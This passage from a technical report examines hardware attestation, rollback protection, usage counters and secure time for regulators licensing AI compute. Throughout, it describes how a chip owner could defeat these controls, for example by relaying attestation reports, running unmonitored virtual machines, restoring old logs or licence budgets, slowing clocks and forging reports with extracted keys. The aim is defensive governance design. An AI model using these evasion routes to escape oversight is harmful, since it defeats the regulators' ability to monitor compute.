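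The verifier can connect the two reports in this way:

1. When the virtual machine starts, NVIDIA's driver inside it performs a handshake with the attached GPU. They agree on a shared secret and derive the keys that encrypt the traffic between them, so the hypervisor cannot read it.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, N.
3. Software in the virtual machine creates a new key pair for talking to the verifier. Call the public half K. The software also asks the attached GPU for a report, G, that includes N.
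4. The software computes D = Hash(N || K || G), where || means "followed by", and asks the main processor for a report with D in the 64-byte field.
5. The verifier checks both reports, computes D again and confirms that it matches.
6. The verifier uses K to set up an encrypted connection, which only the holder of the matching private key can complete.

D proves that this virtual machine supplied this GPU report, but not that the virtual machine uses this GPU. For that, the verifier relies on the software to reject a report from any GPU with which it has no encrypted session, and to check again if someone resets or swaps the GPU. The verifier can know that the software behaves this way only if somebody has reviewed it and its hash is part of the main processor's report.

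*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts NVIDIA's report and details of the server into the user-data field of a TDX quote. The virtual machine's disk stays encrypted if attestation at launch fails. According to Intel (2026), its commercial verification service collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU separately, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA for checking, and returns one signed result. A joint result shows that both reports passed, but the regulator would still want the virtual machine's software to link the two reports.

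### From one GPU to thousands

Gu and colleagues tested a server with eight H100s, but its protected mode could at the time give a virtual machine only one of them. By June 2026, Intel could check up to eight GPUs in one request, returning an overall pass or fail and details for each GPU, and it listed the H100 and the newer B200 as supported. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A verifier can therefore treat an eight-GPU server as one protected unit.

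Clusters are harder to attest than single servers. *C8s* (2026) extends the approach to Kubernetes, a common system for managing many servers, by including GPU evidence in each server's combined report. With eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 reports, which would not by themselves show which servers were working on the same training run. NVIDIA claims its verification service can handle data centres with thousands of GPUs, but this claim is about how many requests the service can answer.

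### Connecting a hash to code that someone has reviewed

A measurement identifies code without showing what the code does. If a supplier adds a backdoor to a program before measuring it, the report will identify the program accurately without revealing the backdoor. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) accepts this limit in designing a system for public funding agencies. The system produces a signed record that links an applicant's submission, the model and scoring rules, and the resulting evaluation. An appeals board could confirm that the agency used the declared model on the unaltered submission, but not that the score was fair.

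As with Caliptra's firmware, an outsider can connect the hash to published source code if the build is reproducible. Reproducibility requires the developer to fix the exact version of every tool and library. Asad and colleagues note that a single timestamp inside a program, or one library without a fixed version, is enough to change the measurement. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a common substitute for cases where full reproducibility is too difficult, in which a build service signs a statement about how it made the file. The auditor then has to trust that service.

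If an AI company refuses to publish its code, an auditor could examine it in confidence, build it, and sign the resulting hash as a reference value. The regulator's verifier would accept only hashes the auditor had signed. AMD's processors can apply a similar rule at launch. The virtual machine's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the processor won't start the machine if the actual measurement differs. A verifier can also accept any image approved by a listed signer, so it doesn't have to track every permitted hash. If the auditor later finds a flaw, the verifier must stop accepting the old hash.

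Transparency logs, the public records that make it harder to keep versions secret, use hashes to expose any later edit. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which the operator signs. Any change to an old entry changes this final hash. To prove that one entry is in a log of a million, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. Outsiders still have to compare the signed hashes they receive, since the operator could show different logs to different people.

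### Changes after launch

Launch measurements can miss settings that matter as much as code. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. If the measurement does not include start-up options, an operator could start approved software with its logging turned off and the report would look the same. A hash of a model can also be incomplete, for instance if the software computes it before it has finished converting the model's numbers into the form it will use. Two models that behave differently could then share a hash.

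Attackers can also exploit a flaw in approved software while it is running. Linux can measure programs as they start, and a verifier can repeatedly request the updated record. Ruffin and colleagues tested Keylime, an open-source system that does this. Sasaki and colleagues report that unexpected operating-system updates caused false alarms in those tests, and that Ruffin's team found five ways to evade detection. Removing software that could change the machine is probably more reliable than monitoring every change. Some private AI services leave out remote login and the tools that install new programs.

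### Relayed answers

The owner of a machine with altered firmware could forward the verifier's nonce to a genuine machine, then present the valid, fresh report it returns as coming from the altered one. Bryan Parno described this attack on TPMs in 2008 and called it the cuckoo attack.

The usual remedy is to bind the report to the communication channel, as K does in the GPU example. B's software creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the report. A can still forward messages, but it cannot read or answer them. RA-TLS does this for ordinary secure web connections by putting the report in the machine's certificate. The protection fails if an attacker takes over B's software before it requests the report, because the attacker can then put the hash of a key that A holds in B's report.

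Channel binding gives customers all the assurance they need about where their data will go. A regulator may want to know whether A is compliant, and a secure connection to B does not establish that. The attestation report therefore has to identify the chip, and the regulator needs a list of the chips that should be reporting. AMD's ordinary reports contain a chip identifier. AMD also lets cloud providers use a different kind of key, whose certificate does not reveal the chip, because some providers do not want customers to identify individual machines. If the regulator received only reports signed with this second kind of key, an owner could use one compliant server to produce the reports for ten.

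Some designs add network checks. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* requires all later requests from a virtual machine to come from the same internet address. This makes relaying harder for an outsider, but a data-centre owner could route another machine's traffic through that address. An address is also poor evidence of physical location, so location needs separate checks.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

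Apple has used many of these remedies since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which runs on servers with Apple's own processors and handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Before sending a request, the user's device checks a server's certificate and attested software measurement, and confirms that the measurement is in Apple's public transparency log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address and makes it harder for Apple to direct one person's requests to a compromised server.

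Apple said it would publish the software image of every production version within 90 days of adding it to the log. It has released a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac, and source code for some security-critical parts. Outsiders can therefore inspect the compiled software but cannot rebuild all of it from source.

A regulator could take the place of the user's device, issuing a licence where the device would release data. However, Apple designs the processors, certifies their keys, writes the software and operates the servers. This may be acceptable to iPhone users, who already trust Apple's hardware, but a regulator checking Apple would be relying on Apple's own certificates. The same problem would arise with other cloud companies that design their own AI chips, unless someone else certified the keys.

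The log also covers only the servers that receive users' requests. It gives no information about any other computing Apple might do.

### Work outside the attested machine

Even a chip that the regulator knows about can do unreported work. Gloria Z therefore distinguishes attesting a deployment from monitoring a whole chip. The hypervisor can start a second, unmonitored virtual machine with a different model, and the first virtual machine cannot detect it. An owner could also answer a check, restart the GPU without its protected mode, use it for something else, and restore the mode before the next check.

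Small leaks add up. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the owner diverts 1% of them, the calculation is:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The figure of 10²⁴ operations is the "strict threshold" in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence. Gloria Z stresses that the calculation is rough, but a regulator could accept accurate reports from 99% of the data centre's capacity and miss a prohibited training run within four months.

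Closing the gap would require combining attestation with other evidence. Gloria Z suggests monitoring electricity use and network traffic, asking an auditor to repeat randomly chosen computations, and requiring a GPU to prove at short notice that a particular model is in its memory. Researchers have tried some of these protocols with small models, but not yet at the scale of a frontier AI service.

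### Relying on the manufacturer's servers

A verifier needs up-to-date information from the chip's manufacturer. To check an AMD chip, it downloads the certificate for that chip and firmware version and a list of revoked certificates. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of AMD's root certificate, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one during a download.

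NVIDIA divides the work among several services. Its *Architecture Overview* lists one that stores signed reference values, one that checks reports, and one that confirms the certificates behind the reference values are still valid. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a live status check for the GPUs' own certificates. If the service that checks reports is unavailable, Intel cannot issue a combined result, and a long delay may cause the nonce to expire. Intel also offers a local checker, which still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

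These status checks matter because a GPU's certificate may never expire in practice: the expiry date in Intel's sample output is 31 December 9999. If someone extracts a chip's attestation key, NVIDIA has to learn of the theft and revoke the chip's certificate. A verifier that cannot reach the status service must either accept a chip whose certificate might have been revoked or reject one that is probably genuine. The verifier should at least make the request itself, since the chip's owner could block a check that runs on the owner's network.

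The manufacturer's position also gives its government some influence. The US government could stop a foreign regulator from verifying American chips by ordering manufacturers to withhold certificates or reference values. NVIDIA collects the IP addresses of users of its verification service, so it may be able to tell who is inspecting chips and when. Verifiers also have to handle different formats from different manufacturers, because a common format for reference values was still a draft in early 2026, according to IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

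The most serious risk is a false certificate. As Gloria Z notes, anyone who can certify attestation keys can produce valid reports without having a chip. Birkholz and colleagues describe a verifier that stores the keys of individual machines instead of accepting every key the manufacturer certifies, which would limit this risk. A regulator could record each chip's key in a register during an inspection or at import, so that a key invented later would not match. AMD's attestation keys change with each firmware version, so the regulator would have to update the register after every upgrade. The regulator would also still have to trust that the factory had not kept a copy of the secrets it put into the chips.

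## Protection against rollback, from stored counters to versioned keys

Old firmware keeps its valid signature, so secure boot does not stop an owner from reinstalling it to restore a known flaw. Attackers and researchers have both used this rollback against ordinary PCs.

The BlackLotus malware, which later filled up Secure Boot's deny lists, is one example. In January 2022, Microsoft fixed the bootloader flaw that BlackLotus exploited, but it did not add the old bootloaders to the deny list, so even fully updated PCs still accepted them. By the time the security company ESET published its analysis in March 2023, BlackLotus was copying an old, genuine bootloader onto the machines it infected and could switch off Windows security features.

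The other case is Windows Downdate, which Alon Leviev of the security company SafeBreach presented in August 2024. He showed that someone with administrator rights could use the Windows update process to replace current parts of Windows with older, genuine ones. This brought back flaws that Microsoft had already fixed, while Windows still showed as fully up to date. Microsoft began fixing some of these weaknesses, but it did not treat an administrator's control of the update process as a security flaw, since administrators control the machine anyway. That position is reasonable for a PC, but a regulator could not take it for a licensed chip, because the chip's owner is also its administrator.

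### A minimum version that only rises

Manufacturers usually block old firmware with a security version number (SVN), which they raise when they fix a security flaw. Each signed firmware file contains its SVN, and the chip stores the lowest SVN it will accept. At start-up, the chip checks the signature and rejects firmware whose SVN is below that minimum.

The SVN is separate from the release number that customers see. In this invented example, releases 3.0 and 3.1 share a bug that lets users skip the licence check:

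| Release | SVN | If the chip's minimum is 1 | If the chip's minimum is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (has the bug) | 1 | Runs | Refused |
| 3.1 (faster, same bug) | 1 | Runs | Refused |
| 4.0 (bug fixed) | 2 | Runs | Runs |
| 4.1 (new feature) | 2 | Runs | Runs |

With the minimum at 2, the owner can still go back from 4.1 to 4.0 if the new feature causes trouble. One number also blocks every affected release, whereas a deny list needs an entry for each file.

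The minimum must be stored where the owner cannot lower it. Fuses are suitable because each one can change only from 0 to 1, but this rules out ordinary binary counting, because going from 1 to 2 (01 to 10) means turning a 1 back into a 0. The simplest solution is to burn one more fuse at each step, so that 000, 001, 011 and 111 stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. A chip with 32 of these fuses can raise its minimum only 32 times. Rewritable memory avoids this limit, but the designer has to protect it.

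Somebody also has to raise the minimum firmware version. Petrie suggests that the factory do this for new chips, and that owners of existing chips do it when they first install licensing firmware. An owner can delay this indefinitely, and until then the chip will accept any signed release at or above its old minimum.

A regulator therefore needs to know the stored minimum as well as the version now running. Otherwise an owner could install 4.0, send the monthly report, and go back to 3.0 the next morning. Petrie would like attestation reports to include the minimum. AMD's server processors already report something similar. According to Asad and colleagues, the report gives the version now running, the version whose key signed the report, and a "committed" version, which is the oldest the platform is meant to accept. A regulator could withhold the next licence until the committed version includes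 the fix.

### No way back

Once the minimum has risen, owners cannot return to 3.1, even if 4.0 makes their chips crash. If 4.0 prevents a chip from starting at all, the chip may be useless, because it will no longer run the last release that worked. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by letting people try new firmware before raising the minimum, but during the trial they can also reinstall the old release that contains the flaw.

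Microsoft faced this choice with the BlackLotus bootkit. It began revoking the old bootloaders in stages in May 2023, and at first administrators had to enable the revocation manually. Once a PC has applied the revocation, it will no longer start from older installation discs, recovery drives or backups while Secure Boot is on, and reformatting the disk does not undo the change.

In AI governance, the same mechanism would also keep a bad rule in place. Version 6 of a chip's firmware might count hours wrongly, so that a 2,000-hour licence runs out after 1,000. Or a government might order the manufacturer to add a function that slows down chips in a particular country. Once the minimum rises to version 6, owners cannot return to version 5, even if a court finds the order unlawful. The manufacturer can still reverse the change by giving the code of version 5 a higher SVN and signing it as version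 7. Owners can't do this without the signing key, so they depend on the company that made the mistake or obeyed the order to reverse it.

One safeguard would be to raise the SVN only for security flaws, and to publish which flaw each increase fixes. Owners could then avoid a new rule by keeping their old firmware, but the regulator could respond by refusing them new licences. It would also help to limit firmware to general licence checks and put the details of a rule, such as the allowance, in the licence. A mistake in those details would then lapse when the licence expires, instead of lasting until someone signs replacement firmware.

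### Old data with a valid seal

A chip that refuses old code may still accept old data. A usage meter, for example, has to save its reading when the power goes off. A program in a TEE usually saves data by "sealing" it, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same program on the same chip can use, then storing the result on the owner's disk. The owner cannot read or alter the sealed file but can copy it and put the copy back later. The program will accept the old copy as genuine because the program sealed it.

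*MammothDP* (2026) describes a close parallel to a spent licence. The system answers statistical questions about private data and adds random noise to protect individuals. Each answer still reveals a little, so the system has a privacy budget and must stop answering when the budget runs out. It seals the remaining budget after every answer. If the server's operator supplies an earlier sealed file, the system restores the earlier, larger budget and answers more questions than it should. A meter that seals its remaining hours has the same weakness.

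Other limits fail in the same way. A TPM locks itself after too many wrong passwords, but a cloud virtual machine may have a virtual TPM implemented in software, and restoring a snapshot of the machine restores the TPM too. *SvTPM* (2019) points out that this resets the count of failed attempts, so an attacker can keep guessing. *Chimera* (2026) gives the example of computers that vote on a shared decision, where a computer may vote twice if someone rolls it back.

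Rollback also threatens logs. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) considers an operator who copies an entire disk and later restores it. The restored data and its integrity tags come from the same moment, so the integrity check passes, but every later update is lost. A company could erase an awkward entry from a usage log by restoring a copy of the disk made just before the entry was written. Linking the entries with hashes does not prevent this, because the shorter log is also consistent. The regulator would notice if the company had already sent it a hash of the longer log, so sending hashes more often leaves less time to erase an entry undetected.

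### Counters, crashes and worn-out memory

The standard defence is a monotonic counter that the owner cannot reset. It works like this:

1. Before saving, the program raises the counter, say from 41 to 42.
2. The program adds the number 42 to its data and seals both.
3. After a restart, the program opens the sealed file and reads the counter.
4. If both numbers are 42, the file is current. If the file contains 37, it is old and the program rejects it.

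A power cut between the first two steps leaves the counter at 42 and the newest file at 41, so an honest owner appears to have restored an old file. Saving the file before raising the counter avoids this, but the program must then accept a file that is one step ahead of the counter. A dishonest owner could cut the power before the counter rises, run the step again with different inputs, and keep whichever result they prefer.

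*Memoir*, a 2011 design by Bryan Parno and colleagues, deals with this by storing a hash of the program's whole history of requests in the TPM. After a crash, the program can repeat its last request and get the same result, but nobody can substitute a different request.

The memory behind a counter is also slow and wears out. One version of *Memoir* therefore kept the running record in a TPM register and copied it to permanent memory only when the power failed, which requires a backup power supply. In their 2017 paper *ROTE*, Sinisa Matetic and colleagues measured the counters that Intel then provided for SGX. Each increase took roughly 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about a million writes.

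A meter that saved its reading every minute would make a million writes in just under two years. If it saved once an hour, the memory would last more than a century, but an owner could repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes to keep that use off the record. The meter can prevent this by deducting each hour before the chip uses it, so that an owner who cuts the power loses the rest of that hour.

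Petrie's simplest design is the extreme version of this approach. The chip marks an entire licence as used before starting work, and the owner loses whatever remains when the power goes off. This requires only one permanent record per licence, which could be stored in spare fuses. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them, although NVIDIA's public documents do not specify how much secure memory the H100 has left. At one fuse per 2,000-hour licence, 100 fuses would cover 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. If the regulator renewed licences weekly, the fuses would run out in less than two years. Larger licences use fewer fuses, but the regulator has to wait longer for an existing licence to run out.

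Petrie suggests that a chip without suitable memory could request permission each time it starts. The chip includes a nonce in its request, and the regulator signs a reply to that request. The chip then does not need to store a record of which licences it has used, but it cannot start unless the owner can exchange messages with the regulator.

### Replay-protected storage

Many phones and cars have flash storage with a replay-protected area. The processor and the storage chip share a secret key. Every write includes the current write count and a code computed with the key, so the storage chip can reject a replayed command. Every read request includes a nonce, so the processor can reject a replayed response.

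Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) built Keyfort, a set of protections that can use such storage, and describe it in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*. RISC-V is an open standard for processor designs. Their main example is a car with features billed by subscription or by time. The possible attackers include the car's owner, so the problem resembles that of a licensed chip. Keyfort extends the Security Monitor, the small piece of firmware that enforces the TEE, to record the latest version of each program, supply monotonic counters and limit how many copies of a program can run at once.

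Keyfort adds about 750 lines of trusted code: 160 for rollback and copying, 50 for time, and 540 for updates and moves to another device. The addition is small enough for the thorough review that James Anderson's panel wanted in 1972. In tests on a small RISC-V board, using a counter increased the time needed to read or write saved data by 0.88% to 1.63% for 16 bytes and by less than 0.01% for one megabyte.

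Wilde and colleagues also measured how long a program stops during updates and moves. For programs with up to 16 kilobytes of saved data, an update interrupted service for less than 10 milliseconds and a move for less than 0.7 seconds. With one megabyte, the interruption rose to 2.9 seconds for an update and 3.7 seconds for a move. These delays do not occur every time the program checks for rollback.

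The version records and counters must survive a restart, so Keyfort needs storage that the owner cannot roll back. Otherwise, the owner could restore old counters along with the old data. Writing each new count to this storage would take extra time, which the measurements do not appear to include.

The connection to a separate storage chip is another weak point. *Hello Again* (2026) examined replay-protected counters in the flash chips of PCs with AMD and Intel processors. Because of flaws in how the PCs used the counters, researchers with physical access to the wiring could restore old data without detection. They could then keep guessing a user's Windows Hello PIN, and they also used the method against BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption system. A licensed chip's owner would have the same physical access, which is a good reason to put the counter inside the processor.

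Even a perfect counter may not stop an owner from running two copies of a program at once. Two copies of a meter could each open the current file, find 2,000 hours left and allow 2,000 hours of work. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, analysed 72 proposed systems and found that roughly 20% were open to this attack. Some of the vulnerable systems used monotonic counters and were safe against ordinary rollback. Keyfort allows only one copy by default and includes the permitted number of copies in its attestation report.

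### Counters on other machines

*ROTE* avoided slow local memory by spreading the counter over several machines. When a program saves its data, it sends the new count to TEEs on the other machines and waits for enough of them to confirm. After a restart, it asks them for the latest count. Matetic and colleagues found that this took only a few milliseconds on a local network. An attacker has to reset all the participating machines to roll back the data.

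That is hard for an intruder but perhaps not for a company that owns every machine in the group. A version for AI governance would need some of the machines to belong to the regulator, or to companies that would not help each other cheat. Messages would then travel further, and a network failure could stop legitimate work.

Later systems protect more than a count. *Rollbaccine* (2025) sends disk writes to backup machines, so the current data exists elsewhere, and works with existing programs. The paper contrasts this with Nimble, which also resists rollback but does not protect programs automatically. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) focuses on cloud services, which restart often and can receive old data each time. It limits the period open to attack to a short, fixed time, or lets developers remove it altogether, in exchange for more computing resources.

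| Where the record is | Main cost | What an owner needs to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses in the chip | Few spare fuses | A physical attack on the chip, or a flaw in its firmware |
| Counter in TPM or SGX memory | Slow, and wears out | An attack on the memory or the connection to it |
| Replay-protected flash | A separate chip to protect | Access to the wiring and a flaw in how the system uses the counter |
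| A group of machines | Delay, and reliance on a network | Control of all the machines |
| The regulator's server | A message at every start | A flaw in the chip's request or the regulator's reply |

Data centres also restore old data to recover from problems such as a corrupted disk or a bad setting. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, object that earlier defences treat every rollback as an attack and so prevent legitimate repairs. Their system, Rebound, permits a rollback if a stated policy authorises it, and keeps a tamper-evident record of all changes. The paper reports that Rebound added less than a second to the build time of simple software and less than 5% to that of complex software. A regulator could use a similar record to let a company restore a damaged meter from a backup, then deduct the hours used since the backup was made.

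### AMD's versioned keys

Enforcing a minimum version stops old firmware from running. AMD's method for protected virtual machines also prevents old firmware from being mistaken for new firmware if it does run.

In the first generations of AMD's technology, SEV and SEV-ES, each chip had one permanent attestation key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. Robert Buhren, Christian Werling and Jean-Pierre Seifert showed in 2019 that an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to extract the key, and then forge reports for any version, as Shen and Qin recount. Updating the firmware did not help, because the key stayed the same.

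AMD's next generation, SEV-SNP, derives a different key for each version from a root secret fixed in the chip. The derivation uses a hash, which is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Write R for the root secret, H for the hash and kᵥ for the value that version v receives. Versions run from 0 to 255, and the chain starts at the top:

k₂₅₅ = R

kᵥ₋₁ = H(kᵥ)

Each step down adds one hash, so version v receives R hashed 255 − v times. For versions 5 and 4, this gives:

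k₅ = R hashed 250 times

k₄ = R hashed 251 times = H(k₅)

Version 5 can hash its own value once to obtain version 4's, but version 4 cannot obtain version 5's because it would have to reverse the hash. Before the firmware starts, the boot ROM is supposed to calculate the right value for the installed version, erase the values for higher versions and block access to R.

AMD chose this direction because its servers may need time after an update to supply certificates for the new key, and until they do, the new firmware can sign reports with the old one. An attacker who extracts version 4's value can forge reports for version 4 and below but not for version 5, so a verifier who requires version 5 will reject the forgeries.

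The real chain covers three layers of updatable software, each with its own SVN: the security processor's bootloader, the firmware that manages protected virtual machines, and the main processor's microcode (its internal low-level instructions). The chip repeats the process for each layer, so the final key depends on all three versions. At the end of each layer, a hash with a fixed prefix separates the result from the chain that produced it.

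This protection depends on R staying secret. Someone who has R can hash it 250 times and sign as version 5, or hash it 200 times and sign as version 55, which AMD may not have written yet. A new release cannot restore the protection, because its key also comes from R, which is stored in the chip's fuses. Each chip has its own root secret, so leaking one chip's R compromises only that chip.

In May 2026, Shen and Qin found that software alone could extract this secret from EPYC Milan processors. The guarantee therefore no longer holds for that generation. The Berlin fault-injection work of 2021 had already exposed the secrets of AMD chips up to the same generation, but it required physical access.

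Shen and Qin reported the boot ROM flaw to AMD on 6 January 2026 and the fuse weakness on 8 April. AMD issued a security brief on the boot ROM flaw. On 29 April it replied that its internal expert saw no need to act on the fuse weakness, because an attacker would first have to exploit the boot ROM flaw, which relied on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

The attack depends on an older flaw, as AMD said, but this is weak reassurance. AMD dealt with that flaw in 2021 by issuing new firmware with a new key, so that verifiers could recognise machines still running the old version. Shen and Qin say that the boot ROM has no rollback protection, so anyone who controls a server can reinstall the old firmware. Versioned keys were AMD's defence against this kind of rollback.

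Shen and Qin suggest protecting the relevant fuses against later changes and auditing the boot ROM more thoroughly. They also discuss mixing a hash of the firmware into the key, so that altered firmware would get the wrong key even if it claimed a high version number. But new firmware could no longer derive the keys of older versions, and AMD could not issue several releases under one SVN. Mixing in the hash also would not help if R leaked, because anyone with R could compute the key for any firmware whose hash they knew.

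Changes to the boot ROM or the fuse circuits can only protect future chips. For Milan servers already in use, a registry of chip identifiers would stop an owner from using one extracted secret to impersonate many machines. However, the owner could probably repeat the software attack on each server. The regulator would therefore have to inspect the servers or refuse to license work on them.

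## Secure time, from trusted clocks to metered licences

A chip that refuses old firmware and old data may still accept an expired licence if its owner controls the clock. Other parts of a governance component also depend on time. A certificate is valid only between two dates. A list of revoked keys is useful only if it is recent, and the owner can withhold newer lists. A usage log should show the order in which jobs ran, and a regulator may set deadlines for reports.

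### Date, elapsed time, order and freshness

It is easy to assume that all of this requires a trusted clock, but the tasks involve four different needs:

| Need | Typical question | Example | What can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Is it 31 March yet? | Licence expiry, certificate validity | A trusted source outside the chip, or a clock that never stops |
| Elapsed time | Have 30 days passed since activation? | A licence that runs from first use | A counter that ticks at a steady rate |
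| Order | Which job ran first? | Usage log | A monotonic counter or a chain of hashes |
| Freshness | Is this message a replay? | Attestation report, new licence | A nonce |

If every licence must contain the chip's latest nonce, the chip can reject old licences without relying on a clock. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes 128-bit nonces and calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. But the nonce proves only that the regulator signed the licence after the chip asked for it, so the owner could keep the signed licence for a month before giving it to the chip.

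A chip can also put log entries in order without a clock, and a regulator can then tie them to dates. Each day, the regulator signs a statement of the date and the chip adds it to the log, so every later entry must have been made on or after that day. When the chip sends back a hash of the log, every entry the hash covers must have been made before it arrived. Reporting deadlines are simpler to check, because the regulator can use its own clock to record when each report arrives.

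The date and elapsed time are harder, because the chip has to rely on equipment that its owner can reach.

### Clocks inside the machine

An ordinary PC has a battery-powered clock that keeps the date while the machine is off, but the owner can reset it. A chip could save the latest date it has seen and reject any earlier date, but the owner could still keep resetting the clock to that saved date.

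A TPM has a better clock, which counts milliseconds while the TPM has power. The owner can move the clock forward but cannot move it back without clearing the TPM. The TPM also counts how often the machine has reset or resumed from sleep, and it can sign reports of the clock and these counts. If two reports show the same counts, the clock ran without a break between the reports. If a count has risen, the machine may have been off for an unknown length of time.

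The owner can also change the speed of a TPM's clock. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) notes that misconfiguring a TPM can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, the clock would take about 44 days to count 30 days.

Processors have tick counters that the operating system or hypervisor can normally change, but confidential virtual machines have some protection against this. Intel's TDX detects when the hypervisor has shifted the counter and raises an error. AMD's SecureTSC feature gives each virtual machine a counter that rises steadily even if the hypervisor changes its own counter. A licence check inside one of these machines could measure elapsed time fairly well. However, the protection depends on a large TCB, and researchers are still finding ways to attack it.

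Keyfort, the set of RISC-V protections from the previous section, also uses a tick counter. Wilde and colleagues warn that any firmware running at the processor's highest privilege level can set this counter to any value, and suggest letting only the Security Monitor access it. Even then, the counter gives only the number of ticks since the last restart. If an owner switches the device off for a week, that week doesn't count against them, and the device cannot detect from the counter that it has passed.

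### Authenticated network time

Computers usually get the date from a server through the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The client notes when it sends a request (T₁) and when the reply arrives (T₄). The server notes when it receives the request (T₂) and when it replies (T₃). The client then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's:

offset = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

This formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long. Suppose the client's clock is correct, each message takes 15 milliseconds and the server replies at once. With T₁ = 0, T₂ = T₃ = 15 and T₄ = 30, the offset is zero. If the owner delays the reply by 100 milliseconds, T₄ becomes 130 and the offset becomes −50. The client then sets its correct clock back by 50 milliseconds, although the owner has not forged any message.

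NTP originally gave clients little protection against false replies. *RFC 8915*, by Franke, Sibold and colleagues, describes Network Time Security (NTS), in which the client and server agree on keys over TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and use them to authenticate each time message. The owner can no longer forge a reply but can still delay a genuine one, which will pass authentication. *Triad* (2023), which describes a time service for TEEs, notes that secured time protocols in general have this weakness, and that a client cannot distinguish a delayed message from a difference in speed between its own counter and the server's clock.

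For a licence that lasts weeks, delay alone does little harm if the chip limits how long it waits for a reply. The resulting clock error cannot exceed half the round trip, so a chip that rejects any reply taking more than two seconds can be wrong by at most one second. But the chip must measure those two seconds with its own counter, and an owner who can slow that counter can make the chip accept later replies.

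The owner can more easily block the replies altogether. The chip must then rely on its last reading and its tick counter. If the owner also cuts the power, the counter stops. After the restart, the chip can establish only that the date is no earlier than the last one it saved.

NTS also has a circular dependency at startup. It uses TLS to establish its keys, and *Security for Network Time Protocol standardised in RFC 8915*, from SIDN, which runs the .nl internet domain, lists TLS among the protocols that rely on accurate time. A chip that does not know the date cannot properly check whether the time server's certificate has expired, so an owner who had the private key of an expired certificate could use it to impersonate the server.

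*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies a protocol for clients that have no idea what time it is. The client already holds the public keys of several time servers. It sends one of them a nonce, and the server signs the nonce together with the time. The client can use a hash of this answer to make its nonce for the next server, which proves that the second answer came later. If the second answer gives a clearly earlier time, the client has signed evidence that one of the servers was wrong.

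The IETF's steering group approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol in March 2026, according to IESG's *Document Action* (2026). Roughtime protects clients from dishonest time servers, but a regulator would mainly need protection from dishonest clients. The regulator could adapt the method by putting its public key in the chip and signing the date together with the chip's nonce. This would solve the certificate problem, but the chip's owner could still prevent the signed date from reaching the chip.

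Satellite signals have the same problem. The IETF lists GPS fraud among the threats to time protocols, and an owner is in a good position to commit it because they can put a transmitter next to the receiver.

### Intel's trusted clock and its replacements

Intel once offered SGX programs a trusted clock. As *SvTPM* describes, an Intel enclave read a protected clock in the management engine, a separate processor in the computer's chipset. The enclave gave a program the number of seconds since a reference point, along with a nonce. As long as the nonce stayed the same, the program could measure elapsed time by subtracting one reading from another, even offline.

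Intel deprecated this function in 2020 (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025, *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*). The deprecation also undermined TimeSeal, a 2019 system that protected readings from Intel's clock against delay.

Programs in the first version of SGX could not read the processor's tick counter directly either. *Snort Intrusion Detection System with Intel Software Guard Extension (Intel SGX)* (2018) describes a workaround in which part of the program does nothing but add one to a number, which serves as a clock. The operating system cannot turn this number back, but it can slow the clock by pausing the count. The workaround is enough to protect some applications, but an owner can still extend a licence by slowing the clock.

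T3E (2023) gets the time from the TPM. Reading a verified time from a TPM takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so T3E lets a program use each reading a limited number of times and then makes it wait for another. If the owner delays the readings, the program slows down. T3E's designers expected users to notice this, but the owner of a licensed chip would have no reason to complain, although they would still lose work. The right limit is hard to choose because programs need the time at different rates. The owner can also still change the speed of the TPM's clock. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the trustworthiness of digital clocks, adds that neither TimeSeal nor T3E includes secure synchronisation with an outside clock.

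Triad connects several TEEs, each of which monitors its processor's tick counter. After any interruption, a TEE marks its time as doubtful, because the operating system could have changed the counter in the meantime. It then gets the time from another TEE in the group, or from an outside time server if none can provide it.

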